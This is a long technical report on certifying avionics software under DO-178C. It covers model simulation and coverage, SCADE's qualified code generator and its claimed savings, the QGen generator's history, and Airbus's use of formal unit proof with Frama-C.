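Reviewers check a design model for the same qualities as a textual design, but software can do more of the checking. For example, SCADE's checker finds missing definitions, uninitialised variables and mismatched data types. According to MBAC, the MathWorks tools that check Simulink models, run simulations and measure coverage need to be qualified only to TQL-5. People still have to judge whether the architecture suits the target computer and whether its partitions will keep software components isolated.

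The team writes simulation cases from the requirements above the model. Each case gives inputs and the output the requirements call for. In its memorandum, EASA asks the team to confirm that every requirement it wants to verify by simulation has a case, that the cases include abnormal inputs, and that the simulation procedures reproduce the cases accurately.

The team can reuse the test cases later. Military Embedded Systems describes a sequence in which engineers first test the source code on an ordinary computer, then run the compiled program on the embedded processor or a simulator of it, and finally test the embedded system against a model of the equipment it controls.

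Model coverage analysis measures how much of the model the cases exercised. Its purpose is to find functions in the model that nobody asked for. EASA suggested four criteria:

- all the conditions in the logic
- all classes of valid and invalid input to each functional block, and any singular points
- all transitions between states
- all characteristics of a function in its context, such as a watchdog timer actually triggering

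When the cases leave part of the model unexercised, the team resolves the gap as it would for unexecuted code. A design model may also contain derived requirements, which designers add without taking them directly from the higher-level requirements. If cases based on the higher-level requirements can't fully cover the derived ones, the team may write cases from the model itself.

### A light that turns green, amber or red

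Camus and Dion give the example of a light that indicates how far the aircraft is from its selected altitude. It is green below 100 feet, amber between 100 and 1,000 feet, and red above 1,000 feet. The design model takes a watched value and a reference value as inputs and has two adjustable thresholds, so it can also monitor speed.

```
watched value ----+
                  +--> [subtract] --> [absolute value] --> distance
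reference value --+

distance --> [below low threshold?]  -- yes --> green
                                     -- no  --> amber

distance --> [above high threshold?] -- yes --> red
                                     -- no  --> colour from the test above
```

The written requirement doesn't clearly state which colour applies at exactly 100 or 1,000 feet. The model has to produce a colour, and it produces amber at both. Somebody should confirm that the system team wants this, because the diagram is so precise that the choice looks as if it has already been decided.

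Camus and Dion simulate the model with thresholds of 10 and 100:

| Case | Watched value | Reference value | Expected colour | What the case tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Green | A small distance |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | Amber | Exactly the low threshold |
| 3 | 11 | 0 | Amber | Just above the low threshold |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | Amber | Exactly the high threshold |
| 5 | 101 | 0 | Red | Just above the high threshold |
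| 6 | −12 | 0 | Amber | A value below the reference |
| 7 | 56 | 56 | Green | A reference other than zero |

Together, cases 1, 3 and 5 make each comparison both true and false, which is enough for MC/DC of the diagram, but they would miss some plausible mistakes. If the designer had used "at or above" for the high threshold, only case 4 would fail. If the designer had left out the subtraction, only case 7 would fail, because the reference is zero in all the others.

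Suppose the team had stopped after case 5. All five cases would pass and MC/DC would be complete, but none would have tested an aircraft below its selected altitude. Whether coverage analysis reveals this gap depends on the criterion. Camus and Dion regard cases 6 and 7 as going beyond coverage of this diagram. Under EASA's second criterion, however, negative numbers are a separate class of input to the absolute value block, so the analysis would show that no case had exercised that class. The team would then return to the requirement, which applies in both directions, and write case 6.

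If the designer had forgotten the absolute value block, coverage analysis would not have revealed the omission, because it only measures blocks that are in the model. Case 6 would still have failed, since the light would have turned green instead of amber.

Coverage is better at finding logic that doesn't belong. A designer might copy the monitor from an older aircraft, where a switch kept the light green on the ground. If the new requirements don't mention the ground, no test case tries it. All seven cases pass, but the coverage report shows that one position of the switch was never active. The team must then remove the switch or obtain a requirement for it. Otherwise, a faulty ground sensor could keep the light green in flight.

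### Which objectives simulation can satisfy

Simulation can earn full credit for some of the objectives that teams traditionally meet by reviewing the design. For tests of the compiled program, it can earn only partial credit or none, depending on the test. The table combines EASA's memorandum with summaries of DO-331 from MBAC and from *DO-331/ED-216 Model-Based Development and Verification Supplement* (2026), a page by TASKING, which sells testing tools.

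| Objective | Credit from simulating the design model |
|---|---|
| Low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, are accurate and consistent, and are verifiable | Yes, alone or together with review |
| Algorithms are accurate | Yes, alone or together with review |
| Architecture is compatible with the high-level requirements, consistent and verifiable | Yes, alone or together with review |
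| Design suits the target computer, follows standards, is traceable and has sound partitions | No, needs review or other analysis |
| Compiled program complies with the high-level requirements, and tests cover those requirements | Partial |
| Compiled program is robust with respect to the high-level requirements | Partial in EASA's memorandum, doubtful under DO-331 |
| Tests cover the structure of the code and the links between its components | Partial under DO-331 |
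| Compiled program complies with the low-level requirements and is robust with respect to them, and tests cover them | No |
| Compiled program is compatible with the target computer | No, needs tests on the target |

The design model contains the low-level requirements, but the simulation cases come from the requirements above it, so simulation can't show that the compiled program meets the low-level requirements. TASKING lists compliance with these requirements as partly achievable by simulation in one place and as impossible in another, but the reason it quotes from DO-331 supports the stricter reading. TASKING also excludes robustness without distinguishing between the two levels of requirements, so an applicant who wants credit for robustness should settle the question with the authority early.

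To get partial credit for tests, the applicant has to meet several conditions that EASA and MBAC describe in similar terms:

- The simulation uses the same design model that produces the code.
- The certification plan names the testing objectives that simulation will support.
- The applicant analyses how the simulator differs from the target computer.
- The source code behind the simulation matches the final source code.
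- The applicant identifies and justifies any differences between the two compiled programs.

Even then, some tests must run the final program on the target hardware. Simulation on a workstation can't show whether the program responds in time on the aircraft's processor or works with its input and output hardware.

EASA's current guidance, AMC 20-115D, also requires applicants to identify each review objective they plan to meet by simulation. For each one, they must justify in detail how the simulation fully satisfies it.

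Complete model coverage does not normally replace structural coverage of the code. TASKING quotes an answer from DO-331's FAQ that allows exceptions only case by case, with the authorities' agreement. Most organisations therefore do some verification in the model and then confirm the results on the target hardware.

### Does checking the model save money?

The economic argument is that a mistake in the requirements or design costs less to correct before people have written code and tests for it. Camus and Dion put the cost of a minor bug in avionics software at $100,000 to $500,000 and a major one at $1 million to $500 million. They also estimate that using SCADE lowers verification costs by 20% even without a qualified code generator, mainly because its tools check the design. These are a vendor's figures from 2003, and the 20% was projected for a typical project, not measured.

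Airbus Helicopters estimated that up to 90% of the problems it discovered late in development came from errors in the specification and design, not the source code. The estimate appears in *Airbus Helicopters Accelerates Development of DO-178B Certified Software with Model-Based Design*, a MathWorks customer story.

For the air conditioning controller of its EC130 helicopter, the company modelled the system in Simulink and simulated it together with a model of the physical equipment. Engineers then added detail to turn the system model into a software design and generated C code from it. They reused and extended tests at each stage. Software testing took a few days instead of weeks, which the company reported as a two-thirds reduction. It also expected to be able to freeze specifications up to a year earlier than in previous multiyear projects.

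This probably overstates the total saving. The engineers moved much of their testing effort to validating the specification, and the story doesn't give the cost of that work. The 90% is an upper estimate for problems found late, at a company that rarely had difficulties with coding, so we can't apply it to all errors or all companies. The software was also level C, which requires much less structural coverage than level A.

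The team used model coverage reports to improve its tests but did not submit them for certification credit, and it still reviewed the generated code. Much of the benefit seems to have come from finding mistakes early, which a company can do without a certification authority's approval.

The savings also depend on the model being right. A programmer who writes code by hand may notice that a requirement makes no sense and ask about it, but a code generator carries the model's errors into the code. Simulation cases may not reveal an error in a requirement, because their expected results come from that requirement. Simulating the equipment as well, as Airbus Helicopters did, gives engineers a better chance of noticing that the system behaves badly even though the software meets its requirements.

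### The dispute over merging requirements

Companies can save more effort by writing one level of software requirements instead of two. DO-178B allowed this when a team could write code directly from the high-level requirements, but in 2011 EASA objected that some applicants were misusing the provision to put everything in one document. It was concerned that teams would lose the links between what the software should do and how it does it, making the software harder to verify and the effects of a change harder to trace.

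EASA also feared that derived requirements would go unnoticed. In an example from Camus and Dion, a system requirement is that the aircraft keeps its current speed when the pilot switches to automatic mode. While breaking this down into high-level requirements, the engineers realise that the current speed might not be safe to hold, so they limit the stored value to between 120 and 180 knots. Because this limit wasn't in the system requirement, it has to be checked for new hazards as part of the safety assessment. The limit is easy to see when it is a separate high-level requirement, but in a large merged model it is one more block, which a reviewer could mistake for an ordinary design detail.

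Camus and Dion blame repeated rewriting for much of the cost of traditional projects and would have the team describe the software once, then refine that description. DO-331 partly accommodates both positions. It allows one design model to cover both levels of requirements, but Lionne explains that the applicant must then show that the compiled program complies with the model and with the requirements above it, and is robust with respect to both.

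This keeps two sets of tests but loses the intermediate review in which the engineers noticed the speed problem. For something as simple as the coloured light, a reviewer can follow the small step from system requirement to design model. EASA was willing to consider a single level in such cases if the applicant justified it and showed how it would meet every objective. For a large or complex function, a company has good reason to keep separate high-level requirements and use a model only for the design, as in arrangement 1. It can still simulate the design early and has one more chance to catch a mistake before generating code.

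## Generating code with a qualified generator

After a team has simulated and reviewed its design model, somebody has to turn the model into source code and show that the two agree. A qualified code generator writes the code and makes most of the checking unnecessary. The best-established one in aviation is KCG, which is part of SCADE Suite. According to Camus and Dion, Airbus helped define SCADE and adopted it as the successor to its own similar tools.

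### A language with one meaning

SCADE models combine block diagrams and state machines, both of which control engineers already knew. Block diagrams suit calculations that run all the time, such as filtering a sensor reading, while state machines suit behaviour that changes with events, such as the move from one flight phase to the next. Engineers had often used both without exact definitions, so two people could read the same diagram differently.

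SCADE takes its definition from Lustre, a programming language from academic research. A variable in Lustre stands for a sequence of values, one for each cycle of the program. If *z* = *x* + *y*, then *z*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *y*(*t*) in every cycle *t*. To use a value from an earlier cycle, an engineer must insert an explicit delay and specify the value for the first cycle, which has no earlier cycle to draw on.

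Take the requirement that an aircraft stores its current speed when the pilot switches to automatic mode. Let *s*(*t*) be the measured speed after limiting it to a safe range, and let *a*(*t*) be true while automatic mode is on. The stored speed *m* is then:

- *m*(0) = an initial value that the engineer chooses
- *m*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) if *a*(*t*) is true and *a*(*t* − 1) is false
- *m*(*t*) = *m*(*t* − 1) in all other cases

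Anyone who knows the inputs can work out *m* by hand and will get the same answer.

In each cycle the program reads its inputs, computes all its outputs, passes them on and waits for the next cycle, which usually starts on a clock signal. It ignores outside changes while computing. On the diagram all the blocks work at once, but KCG generates code that runs them in a fixed order, with each block after the blocks whose results it needs. No such order exists if two blocks each need the other's output in the same cycle. SCADE checks for this, according to *Efficient Development of Safe Space Software*, a guide from Ansys, a later owner of the tool.

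The state machines follow the same cycle. In one of Camus and Dion's examples, the aircraft leaves the "take-off, on the ground" state when its speed reaches 90 knots. States can contain other state machines, but SCADE excludes some constructs that other notations allow, such as a transition that starts and then backtracks.

All this makes a model deterministic, so the same inputs with the same timing always produce the same outputs. The generated program runs parallel parts of a model one after another, so they can't block each other or compete for the same data.

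### The C code that comes out

The light from the previous section, which turns green, amber or red as the aircraft moves away from its altitude, is small enough to follow into code. With simpler names, KCG's output for it looks like this:

```
void WatchVariable(void)
{
    difference = watched_value - reference_value;

    if (difference >= (difference - difference)) { distance = difference; }
    else { distance = -difference; }

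    if (distance < low_threshold) { first_colour = GREEN; }
    else { first_colour = AMBER; }

    if (distance > high_threshold) { colour = RED; }
    else { colour = first_colour; }
}
```

Each step matches a block in the diagram. A programmer would have written 0 instead of "difference − difference". The longer form is presumably there so that one absolute value block can handle several numeric types. In the real output, thresholds and colours keep their names from the model, and an unnamed connection gets a number followed by the name of its diagram. An engineer can therefore trace any line back to the model.

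KCG uses only a small part of the C language, and most of its restrictions make some later check easier:

| Restriction | Effect |
|---|---|
| The program reserves all its memory in advance | It can't run out of memory in flight, and engineers can read its memory use from the compiler's and linker's reports |
| No function calls itself | The stack, where the program keeps temporary data, has a known maximum size |
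| Loops handle only arrays and delays, with a length fixed at generation | The running time has an upper limit |
| No pointer arithmetic | The code can't calculate a wrong address and overwrite other data |
| No calls to the operating system | The code can run inside a single task or on a bare computer |

Users can choose options, such as whether a block becomes a separate function or part of the surrounding code. Ansys states that these options never alter the model's behaviour.

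### Which objectives disappear

DO-178B listed its verification objectives in tables, and DO-178C keeps them with a few additions. Camus and Dion go through four of these tables and state how SCADE with a qualified KCG affects each objective. Their assessment covers only the part of the software modeled in SCADE.

| Objectives concerning | Eliminated | Automated | Made easier | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
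| The design | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| The source code and its integration | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tests of the compiled program | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Checks on the testing itself | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 17 | 3 |

The design objectives improve because of the language and its checking tools. The ten eliminated objectives in the other rows depend on KCG's qualification.

Reviewers normally meet six of those ten objectives by reading source code. These require the code to comply with the low-level requirements and the architecture, be verifiable, follow the coding standard, trace to the requirements, and be accurate and consistent. KCG's specification defines what code it generates, and qualification provides the evidence that KCG follows its specification, so nobody has to check these points again for each model.

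The "accurate and consistent" objective is the doubtful one. In DO-178B it includes arithmetic overflow and worst-case running time. If a model divides by zero, code generated faithfully from it will too. Camus and Dion themselves say that numerical accuracy needs separate design and verification work, and they recommend that the model's author, rather than a programmer, decide how to handle a zero divisor. Running time still depends on the processor. Part of this objective therefore has to be verified on the model and the target computer.

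The other four eliminated objectives concern coverage: whether tests cover the low-level requirements, and the three grades of structural coverage (statement, decision and MC/DC). Camus and Dion justify dropping structural coverage by going through the reasons why tests might leave code unexecuted:

- **Missing tests.** Nobody needs to test the source code against the low-level requirements, because KCG's qualification already shows that they agree.
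- **Inadequate requirements.** Simulation of the model can reveal these, and model coverage shows how thorough the simulation was.
- **Dead or deactivated code.** KCG adds no code of its own, so any such code comes from something in the model, and the team should look for it there.

The argument is good, but it depends on thorough model coverage, which Camus and Dion called an emerging topic in 2003. They suggested applying MC/DC to block diagrams, but said nobody had shown that it was the right criterion for this use. DO-331 has since made model coverage a normal activity, but model coverage can replace structural coverage only case by case, so an applicant should get the authority's agreement before planning on this saving.

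With a qualified generator, the team also doesn't have to test each generated function separately. It still has to guard against compiler errors, and Camus and Dion propose doing this by testing a sample of generated code that contains every construct KCG uses.

### What the team still has to check

Three objectives remain unchanged: the team must still confirm that the linked program is complete and correct, that its test procedures are correct, and that partitions keep software components apart. SCADE code can't damage other software, but the hardware or the operating system has to protect it from damage by other software.

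Engineers also still have to test the compiled program against the high-level requirements, although replaying the simulation scenarios on the target computer makes this easier. They can generate code from an early version of the model and measure its running time there instead of estimating it.

These tests matter because a generator reproduces whatever is in the model. The white paper contains an example, probably unintended. The requirement is to store the aircraft's speed, limited to between 120 and 180 knots, but the printed diagram reads the altitude sensor and limits the value to between 1,000 and 40,000. KCG would translate that diagram correctly into C, so a review of the C against the model would find nothing wrong. A reviewer who compares the model with the requirement should notice the error, as should anyone who runs a test that expects 150 knots.

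All hand-written code needs the full set of reviews, unit tests and coverage measurements, and its interfaces with generated code need attention too. Ansys advises users to generate all the code in one run, because parts generated separately need extra checks that their interfaces match.

### Why qualification makes the difference

A company can use the same generator without qualifying it, but must then verify the code as if a programmer had written it, because the authority has no accepted evidence that the generator doesn't insert errors. Reviewers still have to read every line, and testers still have to test each function and measure structural coverage. In *Streamlining Software Development with Certifiable Code Generation*, a white paper from the toolmaker AdaCore, Taft names this as one of two main reasons aerospace companies have been slow to adopt generators.

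Camus and Dion estimate that an unqualified generator saves about 15% of the cost if the low-level requirements never change, and 20% if some do, since programmers then also avoid rewriting code. They estimate that a qualified generator saves about 50%. The lower figures are plausible because verification takes up so much of the budget. Most of the additional saving comes from reviews and tests that the team no longer performs. The team also doesn't have to repeat them each time it corrects a requirement.

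The 50% is an estimate of potential savings on a typical project, and it applies only to the part of the application that suits SCADE. Camus and Dion leave this restriction out of their summary. They assume that requirements and design cost as much as before, because engineers use the effort they save in writing them to add more detail and simulation cases.

### Results from helicopters and airliners

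The published results from real projects are consistent with large savings:

| Software | Share of code generated | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilots of the Eurocopter EC135 and EC155, level A | 90% | Development time halved, compared with hand-coding an equivalent system |
| Secondary flight control computer of the Airbus A340-500, level A | 70% | No coding errors found in the generated code |
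| Aerospatiale's avionics, with its in-house generator | Not stated | Development cost halved and changes three to four times faster, compared with hand-coding |

Eurocopter developed the EC155 autopilot's operational functions, and the equipment maker SFIM developed the functions that manage the equipment. Both used SCADE for specifications as well as code. This gave them a common, precise description and let them simulate the software before integration, so some of the time saved may have come from better specifications. Camus and Dion don't say whether the generator was qualified for this project or how similar the "equivalent system" was.

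KCG passed its qualification procedures for the A340-500 computer in January 2002. The absence of coding errors is useful evidence of the generator's quality, since level A software is tested extensively against its requirements, but it doesn't measure what the project saved. If KCG halved the cost of the 70% of the code it generated, and effort is proportional to the amount of code, it would have saved about 35% on the computer's software as a whole.

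The older figures come from Aerospatiale, Airbus's French partner, which had used formally defined models for avionics since the early 1980s. Pilarski (1998), in *Cost effectiveness of formal methods in the development of avionics systems*, reported significant savings from the company's own tool, SAO, and its replacement, SCADE. Camus and Dion cite this work for the halved cost and the faster changes, and say, without giving measurements, that KCG proved just as efficient.

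Aerospatiale paid for its own software, so its measurements deserve more weight than a vendor's projection. But by 1998 its engineers had been using such tools for well over a decade, so a company on its first project would probably save less. None of these results comes from a controlled comparison, in which similar teams build the same system with and without the generator. The vendor or its customers released nearly all of them. The results give good reason to expect a substantial saving, but 50% is too optimistic for a first budget.

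### SCADE in 2026

Esterel Technologies became a subsidiary of Ansys, which now belongs to Synopsys. *The SCADE Certification Kits* (Dion, 2013) reports that 53 aircraft programmes used SCADE under DO-178B. Authorities had certified 30 and were working on the other 23. The programmes included more than 98 systems, mostly at level A, and the authorities included those of the United States, Europe, Canada, Brazil and China. Customers included Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and the Chinese manufacturer COMAC. This record shows that authorities in many countries accept KCG, but it contains no cost data.

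Ansys sells a certification kit with the evidence for qualifying KCG to TQL-1, and SCADE still receives regular updates. Carter (2026), in *Advancing Embedded Software With 2026 R1 SCADE and Scade One Solutions*, advertises "a proven 50% reduction in time and cost", the same percentage as in 2003, but gives no new study to support it.

The company is also developing Scade One, a newer product that can import models from Simulink. In July 2025, Lapouge reported in *Key Improvements in Ansys Embedded Software 2025 R2* that work on qualifying Scade One's code generator had begun. Carter's description of the March 2026 release doesn't mention a completed qualification. A team that starts a level A project now and wants to drop code reviews should therefore plan to use SCADE Suite, unless the vendor can show that Scade One's qualification is finished.

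### QGen and the difficulty of competing

According to Taft, Richa and Toom in *Building Trust in a Model-Based Automatic Code Generator*, SCADE had the only commercial model-based code generator that had reached TQL-1 as of 2016. They were working on a rival, AdaCore's QGen, which generates C or Ada from Simulink models. This was an attractive market because many companies already have Simulink models, which they would have to convert to use SCADE. A converter does much of that work, but engineers still have to specify details such as data types and initial conditions. MathWorks, which makes Simulink, relies instead on an unqualified generator and a separate program that checks the code.

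QGen grew out of publicly supported research. Toom (2016) traces it to Gene-Auto, a European project with 11 partners that ran from 2006 to 2009, and to the 19-partner Project P that followed. *Towards Reliable Code Generation with an Open Tool* reports that Gene-Auto's developers wrote and verified some components with proof assistants, which are programs that help people construct mathematical proofs. AdaCore had released QGen 1.0 by March 2015, with support for about 100 Simulink blocks (Elliott, 2015, *Code generator can handle 100 Simulink blocks*).

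Each block has many variants. A "gain" block, which multiplies a signal by a constant, can work on single numbers, vectors or matrices, with integers or floating-point numbers of several sizes and different rounding rules. The maker has to specify and test every variant. Taft and colleagues estimated that conventional verification of a 100,000-line tool at this level might cost about $5 million. They tried to reduce that cost by building checks into each stage of the generator, so that one test model could exercise many low-level requirements.

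In July 2021 AdaCore announced on Business Wire that Collins Aerospace had chosen QGen for its Perigon flight computer, and described TQL-1 qualification as still in progress. Taft later credited "the TQL-1 release of QGen" with saving Collins's developers thousands of hours, but wrote in the same paper that AdaCore was still qualifying the tool.

It is unclear whether AdaCore ever finished qualifying QGen. The *QGen Toolset Presentation*, part of the user guide, still describes the qualification as under way and lists official support only up to the 2020 version of MATLAB, the software that Simulink runs on. By December 2026, QGen was missing from the tools menu on AdaCore's website, as seen on the page *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*. AdaCore doesn't seem to have announced that it has discontinued QGen, and existing customers may still have support. But a company choosing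 a generator today would need written assurances before relying on QGen.

### Objections from potential users

The history of QGen partly supports the concern about depending on a supplier. An aircraft may need software changes for decades, and the applicant can't easily replace the supplier's share of the qualification evidence. In 2003 KCG's kit contained the qualification plan, the operational requirements and the final summary. The design, source code and test results stayed at Esterel's premises, where the authorities could inspect them on request. Users also rely on the vendor for regular reports of the remaining defects in KCG, because qualification doesn't guarantee that there are none.

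The vendor promises long-term support in reply. Lapouge quotes the research director as saying that nuclear power projects can last 60 years and will need SCADE's stability. This is a statement of strategy, so a cautious customer would want the promise in a contract. If the tool disappeared, a team could maintain the generated C by hand because it is readable, but they would have to review and test it like any other code. Airbus had its own generators and still moved to a commercial one, which suggests that it considered dependence on a vendor acceptable.

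Some companies object to the cost of licences, particularly when every project needs its own qualification kit. Projects may then end up on different old versions of the same tool, because each stays with the version it has qualified. For QGen, AdaCore addressed this by offering a single licence and kit for the whole company, with annual updates. A company could also build its own generator, as Aerospatiale did, but few would, given the $5 million estimate. A vendor can spread that expense over many customers. A small project with little code to generate may still be better off writing it by hand.

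According to Taft, AdaCore's research found that six in ten companies in the high-integrity software industry either translated their models by hand or processed the output of a commercial generator with other tools. Taft blames the difficulty of matching in-house coding standards. Changing the output of a qualified generator defeats its purpose, because the company must then either verify the changed code or qualify the second tool as well.

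Changing the coding standard makes more sense, because many coding rules exist to help people read code and avoid mistakes, and they matter less when nobody writes or reviews the code by hand. Ansys supplies a template of modelling rules that customers can change, and a program that applies the rules that can be checked automatically. A company whose customer or authority insists on a particular style of C should compare it with KCG's output before buying.

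Ansys recommends SCADE for decision logic, filtering and control, but says C or Rust may be better for hardware drivers, interrupt handlers, and routines that encode or decode data. Engineers can declare a C function in the model and connect it like any other block, and the simulator runs it with the rest of the model. The function still needs conventional verification, and KCG's restrictions on memory and loops don't apply inside it. Hand-written code made up 10% of the software in the Eurocopter autopilots and 30% in the Airbus computer, so a company should estimate this share for its own software before relying on a vendor's figure for savings.

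## Replacing unit tests with proof

A team that uses code generators still writes some code by hand, such as hardware drivers, and normally has to test each function in that code separately. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows the team to replace many of those tests with mathematical proof. Airbus has done this since 2002 and calls it "unit proof".

A test shows that a function works for the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers every possible input. Brown and colleagues, who helped to draft the supplement, note that some requirements need proof because no finite set of tests can show that something never happens. However, a proof holds only if its assumptions do, and engineers can prove only the requirements they have written in mathematical form.

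### Three families of analysis

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. A model is formal if mathematics defines exactly which statements its notation allows and what each one means. The model can be a set of requirements, a design or the program itself. The supplement recognises three families of analysis:

| Family | How it works | What it can show | Main difficulty |
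|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive proof | Derives logical conditions from the code and proves them | A function meets its low-level requirements | Engineers must write the requirements as formulas and sometimes help with the proof |
| Model checking | Explores every state the model can reach | The software never enters a forbidden state | Large models can exceed the tool's capacity |
| Abstract interpretation | Calculates with approximations, such as ranges, instead of exact values | No overflow or division by zero, or a safe limit on running time or memory | The approximation can cause false alarms |

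Abstract interpretation needs the least preparation, but checking its false alarms can take a lot of time. For example, a program might take an *x* between 0 and 10, compute *y* = *x* − *x*, and then compute 100 / (*y* + 5). A simple tool that only tracks ranges calculates that *y* lies between −10 and 10, so it warns that *y* + 5 could be zero, although *y* is always zero and the division is safe.

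Tool makers can reduce such alarms by designing a tool for one type of program. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) reports that Astrée, which looks for errors such as overflow, raises almost no false alarms on Airbus control programs generated from SCADE models. Astrée can analyse 500,000 lines of code quickly enough for normal development. Airbus also uses abstract interpretation to calculate upper limits for running time and memory use directly from the compiled program.

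Companies can use formal methods without replacing any tests. Rolls-Royce, for example, uses a model checker to generate test cases for avionics software, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a survey of formal verification.

Companies new to the supplement can consult NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, which Boeing and Rockwell Collins produced under a 2012 contract. The three studies apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same example, a two-channel flight guidance system. They focus on the evidence an applicant could submit for each verification objective and aren't a complete certification effort, so they are more useful as templates than as proof that an authority would accept the result.

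### Why the analysis must be sound

DO-333 requires an analysis to be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The false alarm about *y* doesn't violate this rule, because it wastes an engineer's time but doesn't lead anyone to trust faulty code.

A bug finder that skips the difficult parts of a program and then reports no errors is unsound. It may still be useful for debugging, but if a team dropped its tests because of that report, an error in the skipped parts could reach the aircraft.

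According to Brown and colleagues, the applicant has to show that every notation used in the analysis is precise, justify the soundness of each method, and describe and justify every assumption. A typical assumption is the range of values a sensor can deliver, and the proof doesn't cover what happens if a value falls outside that range.

### Unit proof, step by step

At Airbus, unit proof starts during design. An engineer writes the low-level requirements for each C function as a contract, which states what must be true when the function starts (the precondition) and what must then be true when it finishes (the postcondition). A programmer writes the function, and a proof tool checks whether the code fulfils the contract.

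Brahmi and colleagues published an example from a real driver that manages transfers of data in memory. One of its functions reports whether a transfer is still in progress, has failed or is complete. It reads a hardware status register in which one bit means "busy" and another means "error". In simplified form, the contract is:

```
always:                       read the status register exactly once
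if busy:                      return BUSY
if not busy and error:        return ERROR
if not busy and not error:    return OK
```

The code, also simplified, is:

```
status = channel->status_register;
result = OK;

if (status & BUSY_BIT)        { result = BUSY; }
else if (status & ERROR_BIT)  { result = ERROR; }

return result;
```

Airbus engineers write contracts in an in-house language, DCSL, which a compiler translates into ACSL, the contract language of Frama-C. Frama-C is a set of tools from the French research organisation CEA for analysing C programs. It works backwards through the code from each postcondition to calculate what must be true at the start for it to hold at the end.

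Take the requirement to return BUSY, and write *b* for "the busy bit is on" and *e* for "the error bit is on". The code has three paths, and each one gives a condition:

- If *b*, then BUSY = BUSY.
- If not *b*, and *e*, then ERROR = BUSY.
- If not *b*, and not *e*, then OK = BUSY.

The first condition is always true. The other two end in a false statement, so they hold only if the program never takes those paths, which requires *b* to be true. Together, the three conditions therefore reduce to *b*. The contract requires BUSY whenever *b* is true, so the tool has to prove that *b* implies *b*, which is trivial.

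A statement like this, which must be true for the code to be correct, is called a proof obligation. Real functions produce many, and most are less obvious. Frama-C simplifies them and passes those that remain to Alt-Ergo, an automatic prover.

Now suppose the programmer checks the two bits in the wrong order:

```
if (status & ERROR_BIT)       { result = ERROR; }
else if (status & BUSY_BIT)   { result = BUSY; }
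```

This code returns BUSY only if *b* is true and *e* is false. The tool would therefore have to prove that *b* implies "*b* and not *e*". That is false when both bits are on, so the proof fails.

Unit tests could easily miss the mistake:

| Busy bit | Error bit | Result the contract requires | Result of the swapped code |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | BUSY | BUSY |
| Off | On | ERROR | ERROR |
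| Off | Off | OK | OK |
| On | On | BUSY | ERROR |

A tester who writes one test for each result would probably choose the first three rows, and the swapped code passes all of them. These tests also make each decision come out both true and false, which is enough for full MC/DC because each decision contains only one condition.

A careful tester might well add the fourth row, since it takes only one more test. But a function of twenty bits has more than a million combinations, so a tester has to guess which ones matter.

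The mistake would affect the aircraft only if both bits can be on at the same time. According to the register's description, the error bit stays on until the software clears it, so an old error might still be visible while a new transfer is running. The calling function would then treat the new transfer as failed and might restart it unnecessarily.

The contract also requires the function to read the register exactly once, because the hardware can change the register between readings, and two readings might then describe different situations. In Airbus's older process, engineers could only check hardware access in integration tests, which ran the software as a whole. To include this check in unit proof, the DCSL compiler makes the proof treat each access as a call to a special function that adds the access to a list. The tool then proves that the list contains exactly one reading.

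A proof can fail because the code is wrong, because the contract is wrong, or because the prover couldn't find a proof that exists. An engineer has to find out which. If the code and contract are correct, the engineer can break the obligation into smaller pieces in an interactive editor. The tool saves these steps and repeats them the next time the proof runs.

### Loops

Loops require more human help because the tool can't follow every path through a loop that may run any number of times. Frama-C can sometimes replace a loop with a fixed number of copies of its contents. When this doesn't work, the engineer has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Take a loop that sets the first *n* entries of a table to zero:

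```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { table[i] = 0; }
```

A suitable invariant is that *i* lies between 0 and *n* and that all entries before position *i* are zero. The tool proves three things:

1. The invariant is true at the start, when *i* = 0 and there are no earlier entries.
2. If it is true before a pass, it is still true afterwards, because the pass sets one more entry to zero and increases *i* by one.
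3. When the loop ends, *i* = *n*, so all *n* entries are zero.

This is a proof by induction, and no algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every loop. So Airbus keeps a library of hundreds of examples, which engineers adapt to the variables in their code.

### What replaces structural coverage

A proof doesn't execute the code, so there is no structural coverage to measure. DO-333 defines four other activities with the same goals as coverage analysis:

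- verify each requirement completely, and justify every assumption behind the proof
- show that the set of requirements is complete
- show that the code contains no unintended data flow
- find extraneous code, meaning code that belongs to no requirement, by review or by an analysis that isn't formal

A successful proof covers all the inputs for its requirement, so most of the work in the first activity concerns the assumptions. Unit proofs at Airbus assume that arithmetic never overflows, that all pointers are valid, and that pointers meant to refer to different places in memory do. If two such pointers refer to the same place, the function may overwrite a value it still needs, and the proof won't reveal this. Airbus uses Astrée to check these assumptions on the complete program.

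The requirements are complete if the contract specifies an output for every input, which Frama-C checks automatically. In the transfer example, the line for BUSY covers two of the four combinations of bits, and the lines for ERROR and OK cover one each. If the designer had left out the line for OK, Frama-C would have reported that no line applied when both bits were off.

Moy and Ledinot explain that the cases also mustn't overlap. If the designer had left "not busy" out of the line for ERROR, the function would have to return both BUSY and ERROR when both bits were on, which no code can do. An engineer then reads the contract to confirm that it gives every output a correct value in each case.

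Brown and colleagues describe structural coverage analysis as the fallback for applicants who can't demonstrate that their requirements are complete. A company that wants to save the cost of that analysis should therefore check early whether it can show that its contracts are complete.

The data flow activity is meant to find results that depend on the wrong data. The result of the transfer function should depend only on the status register. If the programmer had left in a debugging variable that changed the result in rare cases, tests might never trigger those cases. At Airbus, the DCSL compiler writes out the intended data flow, and the Fan-C tool compares it with the code.

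Finding extraneous code takes a human reviewer because a proof can succeed despite it. Suppose the transfer function had an extra branch that checked the busy bit again after the code had established that it was off. The branch could never run, so the proof would still succeed, but a coverage report would have shown the branch as unexecuted.

Moy and Ledinot explain that DO-333 doesn't let a formal tool do this job because any practical tool will miss some unreachable code, which makes it unsound for this purpose. But the proofs already show that any code that can run does only what the contract allows, so the reviewer has less to look for.

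The applicant also has to show that the compiler preserves the proved properties, because the aircraft runs the compiled program and not the source code.

### From Caveat to Frama-C

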